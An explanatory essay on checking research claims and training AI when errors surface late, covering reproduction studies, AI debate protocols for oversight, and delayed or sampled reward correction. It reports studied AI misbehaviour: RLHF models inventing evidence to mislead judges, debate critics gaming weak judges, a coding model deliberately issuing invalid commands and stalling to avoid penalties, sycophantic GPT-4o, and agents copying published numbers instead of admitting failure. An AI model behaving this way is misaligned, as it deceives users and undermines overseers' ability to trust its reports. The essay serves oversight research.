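People can also mass-produce papers with real data and real references. NHANES, a US government survey, records people's diets, blood tests and illnesses, and anyone can download the results. An author picks one possible cause and one illness, runs a standard analysis and reports a link between them. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 from 2024, although the search ended in early October.

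Suppose researchers test 40 possible causes against 25 illnesses, or 1,000 pairs. If none of the pairs has a real connection, about 50 will still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. If the researchers write up only those, they add about 50 false findings to the literature. Each paper would pass a rerun, because the data are real and the code does what the paper describes. To catch the problem, a checker would need to know how many pairs the researchers tested, which the papers may not report.

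Suchak and colleagues also found that researchers used only selected parts of the survey. If an author left out some survey years without a good reason, a journal can run the same analysis on those years. A link that was a fluke has about one chance in 40 of passing the statistical test again in the same direction. This check is close to a replication, but the journal only has to rerun the analysis. It won't expose a link that comes from a third factor, such as income, because that link would appear in other years too.

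### How well AI reruns studies

In 2024 AI was a poor substitute for a human checker. The Institute for Replication randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce a social science paper's results, find errors in its code or data and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and the rest had to work through ChatGPT without looking at the paper, data or code. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues first described the trial in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025). The results here come from the final version.

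| Team | Teams that reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Humans using ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| Led by ChatGPT | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The differences between the human-only teams and the others in the number of minor errors found could be due to chance. But teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, perhaps because they relied on its reading of the code.

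The trial tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. Agents that run and repair code by themselves have since become much better at reruns. On CORE-Bench, an earlier test of this skill, the best agent solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks in 2024. By June 2026 the test was too easy to distinguish between the best agents (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026).

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code completed 93.4% of 221 tasks correctly, and got everything right for 78% of the papers. Codex managed 62.1% and 35.8%, partly because it often failed to fix missing software or wrong file paths. As in the 2024 trial, the agents worked only on results that people had already reproduced, so these figures don't show how many published results are reproducible.

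Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents recognised all ten as impossible when they had only the authors' files. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code recognised 63% and Codex 90%, because they tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. A journal that wants an independent check should therefore hide the published results until the agent has produced its own.

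Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, tried this kind of work on a larger scale, with 384 papers from three leading political science journals. Claude directed the process, while ordinary programs ran each paper's code and compared its output with the published numbers. A paper with files to run typically took under ten minutes. Xu and Yang fully reproduced 237 of the 251 papers with usable files, or 94%. They compared only the main estimates in regression tables, so they would not have noticed a wrong graph or margin of error.

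They could not fully reproduce the other 147 papers in the sample, and for 133 of these the authors had posted no files or the data were restricted. Better AI can't supply missing data, but journals can require authors to share them. Xu and Yang estimate that the share of fully reproducible papers rose from 30% before the journals introduced data-sharing rules to 80% afterwards. Data are less useful without code. When the SCORE team had to write its own code, it got exactly the same results less than half the time, according to The New York Times (2026).

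### Errors that a rerun cannot reveal

A result can be reproducible and still be fragile or wrong. Xu and Yang reran a 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia and reproduced every estimate for which they had data. They then repeated the analysis, leaving out a different municipality each time. In the simplest version, the estimate never changed by more than 2%. In a version with more control variables and far fewer observations, leaving out one municipality could change it by 65%.

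AI speeds up reanalysis of this kind too. Xu and Yang ran the same set of tests on 92 studies within days, while an earlier project took about four years to test 67 of them by hand. But people chose the tests, and the tests could not show whether the studies' basic assumptions were true. Finding unexpected mistakes in an analysis is harder, and it was the task AI-led teams did worst at in the 2024 trial. The AI reviewers of 2026 find many more errors but still miss some.

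Replication with new data gains the least from AI. If a study takes a month to plan, ten months to run and a month to analyse, AI that cut the planning and analysis to a day each would save only about two of the twelve months. Simulations are an exception because their new data come from more computing.

### What people build on a mistake in the meantime

The *detection lag* is the time between accepting a flawed claim and discovering its flaw. During the lag, other authors cite the claim, and their readers may never look at the original. Systematic reviews, which combine the studies on a question, can spread it further. The University of Eastern Finland reports that some fabricated references already appear in such reviews. In the CBS News article *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz says fabricated references will also end up in the guidelines doctors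 use to treat patients. Review articles are a particular worry because their rate of fabricated references was 57% higher than that of other papers.

The damage a false claim does before it is corrected depends on how quickly people build on one another's work. Suppose every paper that relies on the claim leads to one more such paper a year. The number then doubles each year, so if the flaw is found after three years, there will be eight papers, including the original. If AI lets researchers take each step in six months, there will be 64 by then. To keep the number at eight, someone would have to find the flaw within 18 months.

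A retraction withdraws only the original paper. Somebody still has to read each later paper to see whether it depends on the claim or only mentions it. Topaz and colleagues want indexing services to attach a warning to a reference wherever it appears, which would at least tell readers of the later papers that something is wrong. Journals and funders can also limit the damage by giving priority to checking claims that other researchers are starting to use. If each step takes six months, finding the flaw after one year leaves four papers to correct instead of 64.

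## Designing a debate in which the honest AI can keep up

A false result can spread for years because nobody is assigned to look for the flaw. In AI debate, every claim has an opponent from the start. The opponent is usually a copy of the same AI system, so it works just as fast. The rules also limit how many statements each side may make, so neither side can win by making more arguments than the other has time to answer.

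Debate reduces how much the judge has to check. Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 sub-claims that take two minutes each to check. Checking them all would take about 33 hours, so a venue with 100 hours of checking time a week could settle three such claims. In a debate, the arguer writes out all 1,000 sub-claims, the opponent names one that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that one. The same venue could then settle 3,000 claims a week.

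Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, showed how little a judge has to read when every step is a simple yes-or-no calculation. Ten bits are enough to name one of 1,000 steps, because 2^10 is 1,024. The judge then reads the step's claimed result and its two inputs, one bit each, which makes 13 bits in all. For an argument with s steps the total is

log₂(s) + 3

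so even a million steps need only about 23 bits. But this result assumes all-powerful debaters, which means that the opponent always knows which step is wrong.

### When the opponent has to search

If exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false and the opponent can only check steps at random, the opponent has a 1% chance of finding it with ten checks and a 10% chance with 100. The opponent has to check 500 steps for a 50% chance.

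Copying helps the opponent if it can check each individual step. A thousand copies can check a thousand steps in the time one copy takes to check one. But copies don't help if the individual steps are too hard to check, as in Barnes and Christiano's RSA-2048 example, where each step covers a range containing far more numbers than all the world's computers could try one by one.

Splitting the argument into levels doesn't help a guessing opponent either. If the 1,000 steps are divided into ten groups, each containing ten smaller groups of ten steps, the opponent has to guess right three times, and its chance of doing so is still one in 1,000. The liar would win 999 out of 1,000 training debates, which would reinforce lying.

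### Letting the honest side check every step

The original debate theorem allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater to a realistic amount but still allows the dishonest debater unlimited computing power. Let T be the number of steps in the task, some of which may require human judgement.

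| Participant | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | About T log T steps of computing |
| Dishonest debater | May use any amount |
| Judge | A fixed number of human judgements, however large T is |

One debater writes out the whole argument. The other goes through it, predicts what a person would say about each step, and points to a mistake if it finds one. People then judge only that step. The honest side can keep up because checking the argument takes about as much computing as writing it. With a legal contract, for example, people would read a few disputed sentences, however long the contract was.

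This works for problems whose solutions a person could verify by reading a complete written argument, given enough time. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements accurately.

People often disagree, so the protocol has a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as badly flawed. It has to estimate the share of people who would agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If its opponent disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study, and the system wins the debate if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

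Here the number of human judgements depends on K, which measures how much small shifts in people's judgements can change the final answer. The number grows with K², so the debate saves no human work once K exceeds the square root of the number of steps, T (about 32 for 1,000 steps). Even a fixed number of judgements can be large. With the constants in the published protocol, a K of 1 requires about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were not trying to make these constants small, but anyone who wants to use the protocol will need to reduce them.

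A more basic limit is that someone has to write out the whole argument. If each claim splits into ten sub-claims, three levels produce 1,000 steps and nine produce a billion. An AI system may also reach an answer by a shortcut that is too long to write out in a form humans can check. In such cases the debaters would want to write out only the disputed branch, but that again lets the liar hide a flaw where nobody can find it.

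### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent win without finding the flaw. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. In the revised version of July 2026, the debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
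2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
5. A computer randomly picks which sub-claims count as true, using those probabilities, and works out whether the main claim would then hold. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
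6. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the two sides repeat steps 2 to 5 on it.
7. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining sub-claim directly, and the prover again gains or loses by how far off the estimator was.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator that lies early and tells the truth later loses more than it gained.

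The earlier claim has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can be confident that the whole claim is false, and gives it a probability of zero. The prover splits the steps into ten groups. Nine of the ten are sound, so the estimator gives each group a 90% probability of being sound. The prover picks a group and splits it again, and the estimator gives each part 99%. At the last level, it gives each step 99.9%.

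If the prover says that 90% is too low for a group, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages zero. The average is also zero if it says that 90% is too high, and the same is true at the other levels. The person at the end will almost certainly find the chosen step to be true. Under the older rules, that would have won the debate for the liar. Here it only confirms an estimate of 99.9%, and the prover gains nothing on average.

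### What the theorem promises

Let d be the number of levels, q the number of sub-claims in each split, and ρ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors. The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts.

An honest prover that knows the answer to every sub-claim, and has a sufficiently stable argument, earns an average of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, however powerful. And for every prover there is an estimator with limited computing power that keeps the prover's average reward at or below

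(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by computing more. Wrong answers therefore lower the prover's reward. If training reaches a point where the estimator responds about as well as it can to the prover, and the prover has chosen its strategy with that in mind, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard the sub-claims are. But this factor grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts each claim splits into. That term is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so practical debates would need to split claims into few parts and use more levels. The estimator's error must also be smaller than the reward for honesty, which shrinks with every level.

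The theorem also proves only that a good enough estimator exists, not how to find one or whether ordinary training would produce one. The proof builds the estimator step by step using the true answers, which nobody has during training.

The estimator must also have access to what the prover knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving said that a stronger prover could make arguments that a weaker opponent couldn't defend against. If the prover and estimator are copies of one system, the estimator comes close to having this access.

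The protocol's main theorem was wrong in an earlier version of the paper because of its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

### Arguments that depend on every step

Suppose each sub-claim in an argument has at most a probability ε of coming out wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the main claim then has at most a probability ρε of coming out wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. This has to hold at every split the debate might reach.

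Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, ignoring constant factors. The following figures apply this estimate to three levels of ten sub-claims.

| How the sub-claims support the claim | ρ | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are true, and the claim fails only if five or more are wrong | 2 | About 8 |
| Two-thirds of studies favour a drug, and the majority decides | 4 | About 64 |
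| All ten must be true | 10 | About 1,000 |

The last row is no better than random guessing. Suppose the 1,000-step proof is sound, but a dishonest estimator gives it the same probabilities as before, from zero for the whole proof to 99.9% for each step. The honest prover can show only that the last step is certain instead of 99.9% likely, and gains 0.001. A liar with an obfuscated argument would average zero, so telling the two apart would take a great many debates.

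The developers choose ρ in advance. If the prover's argument is less stable than they allowed for, an honest prover can lose, so the protocol in effect rejects the argument whether or not it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of safety. The prover needs only one stable argument for each true answer, and training should encourage it to find one, for example by adding independent evidence. The researchers suggest handling mathematics separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

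Barnes, commenting on the same post, praised the technical work but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was to tell honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and the protocol doesn't distinguish them when they are unstable. Irving agreed. How much this limits the protocol depends on how many true claims have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but people would have to judge correctly whether the evidence is independent, which is harder when copies of one AI system produced it.

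Stable arguments are also easier to check without a debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. They designed checks that need only one AI system, for conclusions that would survive a small share of wrong answers. Suppose a conclusion relies on 1,000 human judgements and changes only if more than 50 are wrong. If the AI reports a false conclusion, at least 51 of the judgements it reports must be wrong, and 60 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The AI must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check.

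This method takes 60 checks where a debate takes one, but it doesn't depend on an honest opponent. If only one step in 1,000 contained a fatal flaw, 60 checks would have just a 6% chance of finding it, and Chen and colleagues explain that a verifier would then have to check everything. Such delicate arguments are therefore a problem for both methods. Doubly-efficient debate can handle them because the opponent checks every step, but only when the argument is short enough to write out.

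### What happened when researchers trained debaters

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train AI systems in prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text. Larger commercial models judged the final sub-claims.

The training failed. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate by the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the main claim, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it had the passage. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can teach, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their experiment can't establish that, because it didn't fairly test the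 protocol if the models couldn't split a claim into relevant parts. They also kept the debates shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments.

Simpler debates have worked better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward rose. When another copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held up. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

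The debate needed a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Fixing the number of turns did not stop one side from winning by writing more. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words worked, but they note that a short critique may leave out detail that would help the judge. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

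Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*. The proposer's answers to maths problems improved, but the critic learned to attack everything in harsh language, and the weak judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would agree with a solution, then denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

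A critic can also help without training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking of its own after seeing a critique. Rebuttals after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

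Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* reached a partly similar conclusion. Instead of training models, the team generated many answers and critiques for each question and selected the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally improved the selected answers, but selecting the best critiques made little further difference. Rebuttals helped on two kinds of problem and hurt on formal proofs. The sample was small, and the critics may already have been good enough for these problems.

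These results are good evidence that a critic can protect a weak judge from errors the critic can find. None of the experiments tested whether an honest AI can win when it knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs, along with good human input and some guarantee that training explores enough strategies.

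### Using debate outside training

Human institutions have opponents too, but they can't set the terms as an AI developer can.

| Setting | Who looks for the flaw | Who decides how many claims arrive |
|---|---|---|
| AI debate in training | An AI as fast as the arguer, with a reward for winning | The developer |
| Peer review | Mostly unpaid volunteers | Authors |
| Appeals | The other party, often at its own expense | Losing parties |
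| Replication | Whoever takes an interest, often nobody | Authors |

The narrow dispute is the easiest advantage to carry over. A journal could run an AI critic on each paper, ask it for the most damaging error and its exact location, and have a person check that point. The venue with 200 claims a week and 100 checker hours has half an hour for each claim, which may be enough to check one disputed step but not a whole paper. Letting the critic agree with the author, as Elasky and colleagues did, should reduce invented objections. But if the critic finds nothing, the journal can't tell whether the paper is sound or has a flaw the critic can't find.

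The same uncertainty applies to AI systems in use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to keep running debates after training, without human judges, and to trust an answer unless the opponent objects.

A fast opponent is also affordable. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 on each question, which paid for 52,500 calls to the debating model at about a cent each. Debating a full paper would cost more than debating these short problems, but still far less than a human review.

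Equal ability is harder to guarantee, because an author may use a better AI system than the journal's critic, or know things about the data that no critic can see. The total number of arguments isn't fixed either, because the rules limit what each side says about one claim but not how many claims people submit. A venue still needs a quota or a charge to limit submissions.

The guarantees of prover-estimator debate hold on average over many questions. A developer can tolerate some wrong verdicts if honesty earns more reward over thousands of debates, and losing changes the loser's behaviour. But an author or appellant may have only one case, and a wrong verdict can do lasting harm. People who submit in bulk may also lose nothing when the critic wins.

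Rejecting delicate arguments is also a bigger problem outside training. A developer can leave out training questions for which the AI has no stable argument, but a mathematics journal can't reject every proof that depends on all of its steps. It would have to check each step or ask for proofs that a computer can verify.

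## Training AI when errors come to light after the reward

A judge can accept a wrong answer after a debate if neither debater finds the flaw. A journal that accepts a flawed paper can later retract it. In training, rewarding the wrong answer also changes the AI system that wrote it, and correcting the record later doesn't undo that change.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training loop. A model writes several responses to a prompt, and reward signals rate each one. An update then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the highly rated ones and less likely to produce ones like the rest. The signals may include users' ratings, automatic tests and scoring models that imitate human judges.

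A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which is

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) explain in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* that GRPO gives every part of an answer the same advantage. Suppose a model writes four answers, and the judge gives 1 to a convincing wrong one and 0 to the other three, one of which is right but clumsy. The wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The update makes everything in the wrong answer more likely, including the faulty step and the confident wording, and makes the right answer less likely.

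### How far a flaw spreads before anyone finds it

Suppose a model in training writes 1,000 answers an hour, and its developers update it after every 500. This is a realistic pace. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training in which an audit every one to three days covered 10,000 to 100,000 attempts at tasks, or roughly 140 to 4,200 an hour if each audit covered everything since the last one.

At first, 1% of the answers use a flawed method that the judge slightly prefers. Each update raises the ratio of flawed answers to others by 1%, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic.

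| Detection lag | Answers written | Updates | Flawed answers written | Share flawed at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 24,000 | 48 | About 300 | 1.6% |
| 30 days | 720,000 | 1,440 | About 490,000 | Nearly all |
| One year | 8.8 million | 17,520 | About 8.5 million | Nearly all |

The 30-day lag produces about 1,600 times as many flawed answers as the one-day lag, because the reward keeps making the method more common. The method accounts for half of all answers after about ten days. Real training is less regular, and the judge's preference could be weaker or stronger than assumed here. After a year, the developers have probably released the model and may have trained its successors on its answers.

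### Two flaws that OpenAI found after release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The rollout ended on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

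A less obvious flaw lasted for months. In November 2025 OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the rise didn't seem alarming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company found the cause only after it had released GPT-5.4. One reward, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined. By then the habit had spread to answers without that personality and entered the training data for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but still had to add an instruction to GPT-5.5's coding tool not to mention goblins.

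Mentions of goblins do little harm, and anyone can count them with a text search. A habit of glossing over the hardest step of an argument could spread in the same way and would be much harder to count.

### Learning to convince the judge

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for what people approve of, usually through a scoring model that imitates them. The researchers trained models that are small by today's standards to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

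People approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65% with one scoring model and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programs, it rose by 18 points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote less readable programs that still passed the simple tests people tended to run.

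*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, describes serious faults in this experiment. The scoring models never saw the stories during training. The model that answered the questions saw only the beginnings, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. It could do little but guess and argue persuasively for the guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy barely improved, but it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human judging or retrain the programming model, and they agree that rewarding approval can encourage models to mislead people.

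The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about well-run training, but better evidence about what happens when a judge lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. An obfuscated argument puts a judge in the same position, even if the judge can read all of it.

Later work supports the general concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made models more indifferent to truth. However, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence on flattery as mostly observational, leaving the causes unclear. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic also learned to persuade its judge.

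Models in commercial use also exploit gaps in their rewards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases from the coding tool Cursor, whose developers train its model, Composer, on how users respond to it. The developers used to discard examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because code it hadn't written could not lower its score. The developers noticed and fixed both problems.

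### What theory says about late feedback

Mathematicians study late feedback with a simpler kind of learner. In each of T rounds it picks one of K options, and each option has a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the loss of the single option that would have done best over all the rounds. If it learns every option's loss D rounds late, the lowest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee is of order

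√((D + 1) T ln K)

*Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) credits this result to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002). A delay of 10,000 rounds multiplies the regret by about 100. With ten options and a million rounds, and ignoring constant factors, the regret rises from about 1,500 to about 152,000, or from 0.15% to 15% of the largest possible loss. Reducing that percentage to 0.15% again would take about 10,000 times as many rounds.

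*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method that achieves this. It uses D + 1 separate learners that take turns, so each gets its feedback before its next turn. Each learner plays only T/(D + 1) rounds and has a regret of order √(T ln K/(D + 1)), so the total regret is of order √((D + 1)T ln K). The delay increases regret because no learner uses the others' feedback.

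In the training example, 10,000 rounds take only ten hours, so a 30-day delay multiplies the regret by about 850. With ten options, the formula then gives no better guarantee than the largest possible loss until training has run for 69 days.

Delay makes less difference when the learner sees only the loss of the option it picked, as when a judge scores only the answers a model wrote, because learning is slower to begin with. With K options and a delay of D rounds, the regret over T rounds is of order √((K + D)T). A delay of 10,000 rounds therefore multiplies the regret by about 32 with ten options, but by only about 1.4 with 10,000 options.

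Delay also matters less when conditions are stable. Joulani and colleagues show that if the losses follow fixed probabilities, late feedback adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, by an amount of the order of the number of results still outstanding. In the million-round example, regret would then rise from 1,500 to roughly 11,500. Training is closer to this case when the mix of questions and the judge's weaknesses don't change, and closer to the worst case when the opponent adapts, as in debate.

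### Errors that never come to light

All of these results assume that the learner eventually finds out about every loss. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show what can go wrong when delays keep growing. A forecaster predicts one coin flip once, the next ten times, the next a hundred times and so on, and learns each result only after making all its predictions about that coin. The best forecast is always 50%. But the latest coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far, so whenever it lands heads, a gambler who always predicts heads has a better record than a forecaster who always says 50%. Anyone who rewards the better record will therefore often reward the gambler.

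One proposal is to compare forecasters only on predictions made after the result of the previous one was known. This eventually identifies a forecaster that makes the best possible predictions, if there is one, but there are only very weak limits on how long it takes. It also requires that the results of everything this forecaster predicts eventually become known.

When some errors stay hidden, late correction can make a model's record look better than the model is. Suppose 5% of answers contain a flaw that checkers find within a month, and another 5% contain a flaw that nobody ever finds. If developers penalise the known flaw until it disappears, the known error rate falls to zero, but about 5% of answers are still flawed. That share could even rise, because a model that stops producing one flaw may turn to the other. Obfuscated arguments have the hidden kind of flaw, so slow checks can't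 remove them from training unless somebody eventually learns by other means that their conclusions were false.

### Waiting for the checks

The simplest remedy is to withhold each reward until the checks are finished. This prevents the model from being rewarded for errors that the checks can find. But if each check takes a person two hours, checking 1,000 answers an hour would require 2,000 people working at all times. Most developers could afford to check only a small share of the answers this way, unless the checks were fast and automatic.

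Waiting also makes the data stale if training continues on other answers in the meantime, because the checked answers then come from an older version of the model. Tian and colleagues measure staleness by the number of updates that use one batch of answers, which is typically four. When they raised it to 1,024, standard GRPO levelled off at a lower accuracy, because it excludes parts of an answer whose probability has changed by more than about 20% in either direction. When they loosened this limit, accuracy rose quickly at first and then collapsed.

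They traced the collapse to low-scoring answers. Training kept lowering the probability of the later parts of answers that the model would no longer have started. Once they skipped such answers, the method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models they tested on mathematics. At the example's pace, 1,024 updates take about three weeks, so a wait of that length may be feasible. However, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell with every method it tested as staleness rose from only 4 to 16.

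The developers could instead pause training while people check. Tian and colleagues' method makes this more practical because it divides a run of 4,096 updates into four large stages. A month of checking in each stage would add four months. Standard training collects new answers 1,024 times in a run of that length, so a month's pause each time would add 85 years. Tian and colleagues designed the stages to save computing time and have not tried them with slow checks.

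### Judging simulated consequences

If the real consequences of an answer take too long to appear, an AI system can simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see every product's features, but customers had to ask it about them. In ordinary training, an evaluator rates the chatbot right after the conversation, when a customer is still happy because the chatbot wrongly said a television has 8K resolution. In hindsight training, the evaluator first sees a simulated outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks 8K.

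An AI system played both the customers and the evaluators during training. Afterwards 200 people tried chatbots trained in the two ways.

| Result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

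Ratings taken right after the chat could not distinguish a chatbot that misled people from one that served them well. Hindsight feedback removes the incentive to exaggerate because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. It does so even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, though the chatbot may then learn to fit the simulation's mistakes.

The method adds one simulation per answer, which is far quicker than waiting a month. But in this experiment the simulator only had to look up whether a product had the right features. To simulate what happens after a laboratory relies on a false research finding, it would have to detect that the finding is false. If it misses the flaw too, it will probably simulate a success. The method therefore suits tasks where predicting the consequences is easier than checking the argument. Liang and colleagues acknowledge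 that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

### Going back to an earlier version

Developers who discover a flaw late can correct the scoring model, restore a version of the AI system from before the flaw spread, and train it again. This removes the flaw even if it has affected the system in ways that nobody can trace. In the example, with a 30-day lag, they would lose 1,440 updates and everything else the system had learned in that time.

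They could instead keep the current model and start penalising the flawed method. If each update lowered the odds by 1%, the method would still account for more than half of all answers after 20 days, and returning to the original 1% would take the full 30 days. This would keep the month's other progress but leave a flawed model in use for longer, though the choice hardly matters if the lag is only one day.

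A rollback works only if the developers know what went wrong. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days because the flattery began with a single update. The goblin habit had built up over several models, and OpenAI took months to find the reward that caused it. Developers therefore have to keep old versions, the answers used in each update and each answer's score. They also have to search the training data of later models, because a model that learned from flawed answers keeps the habit even if its own rewards were sound.

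If the corrected scoring model misses a different kind of flaw, the second run may produce answers with that flaw. The developers can test the new scoring model on the flawed answers from the first run, and on new answers written to exploit it, before they spend another month on training.

### Deep checks of a random sample

A developer with few checkers can thoroughly check a random sample and correct the rewards accordingly. Let S be the judge's score, V the score from a deep check, and p the share of answers checked. The reward for an unchecked answer is S, and for a checked one it is

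S + (V − S)/p

Suppose the judge scores a wrong answer 1, a deep check would score it 0, and the developer checks 5% of answers. The reward is 1 if nobody checks the answer, and a check corrects it to −19. The average reward is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, the same as if every answer were checked. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes this kind of correction as a natural default. The drawback is that the reward is noisy, because a few very large corrections have to make up for all the missing ones.

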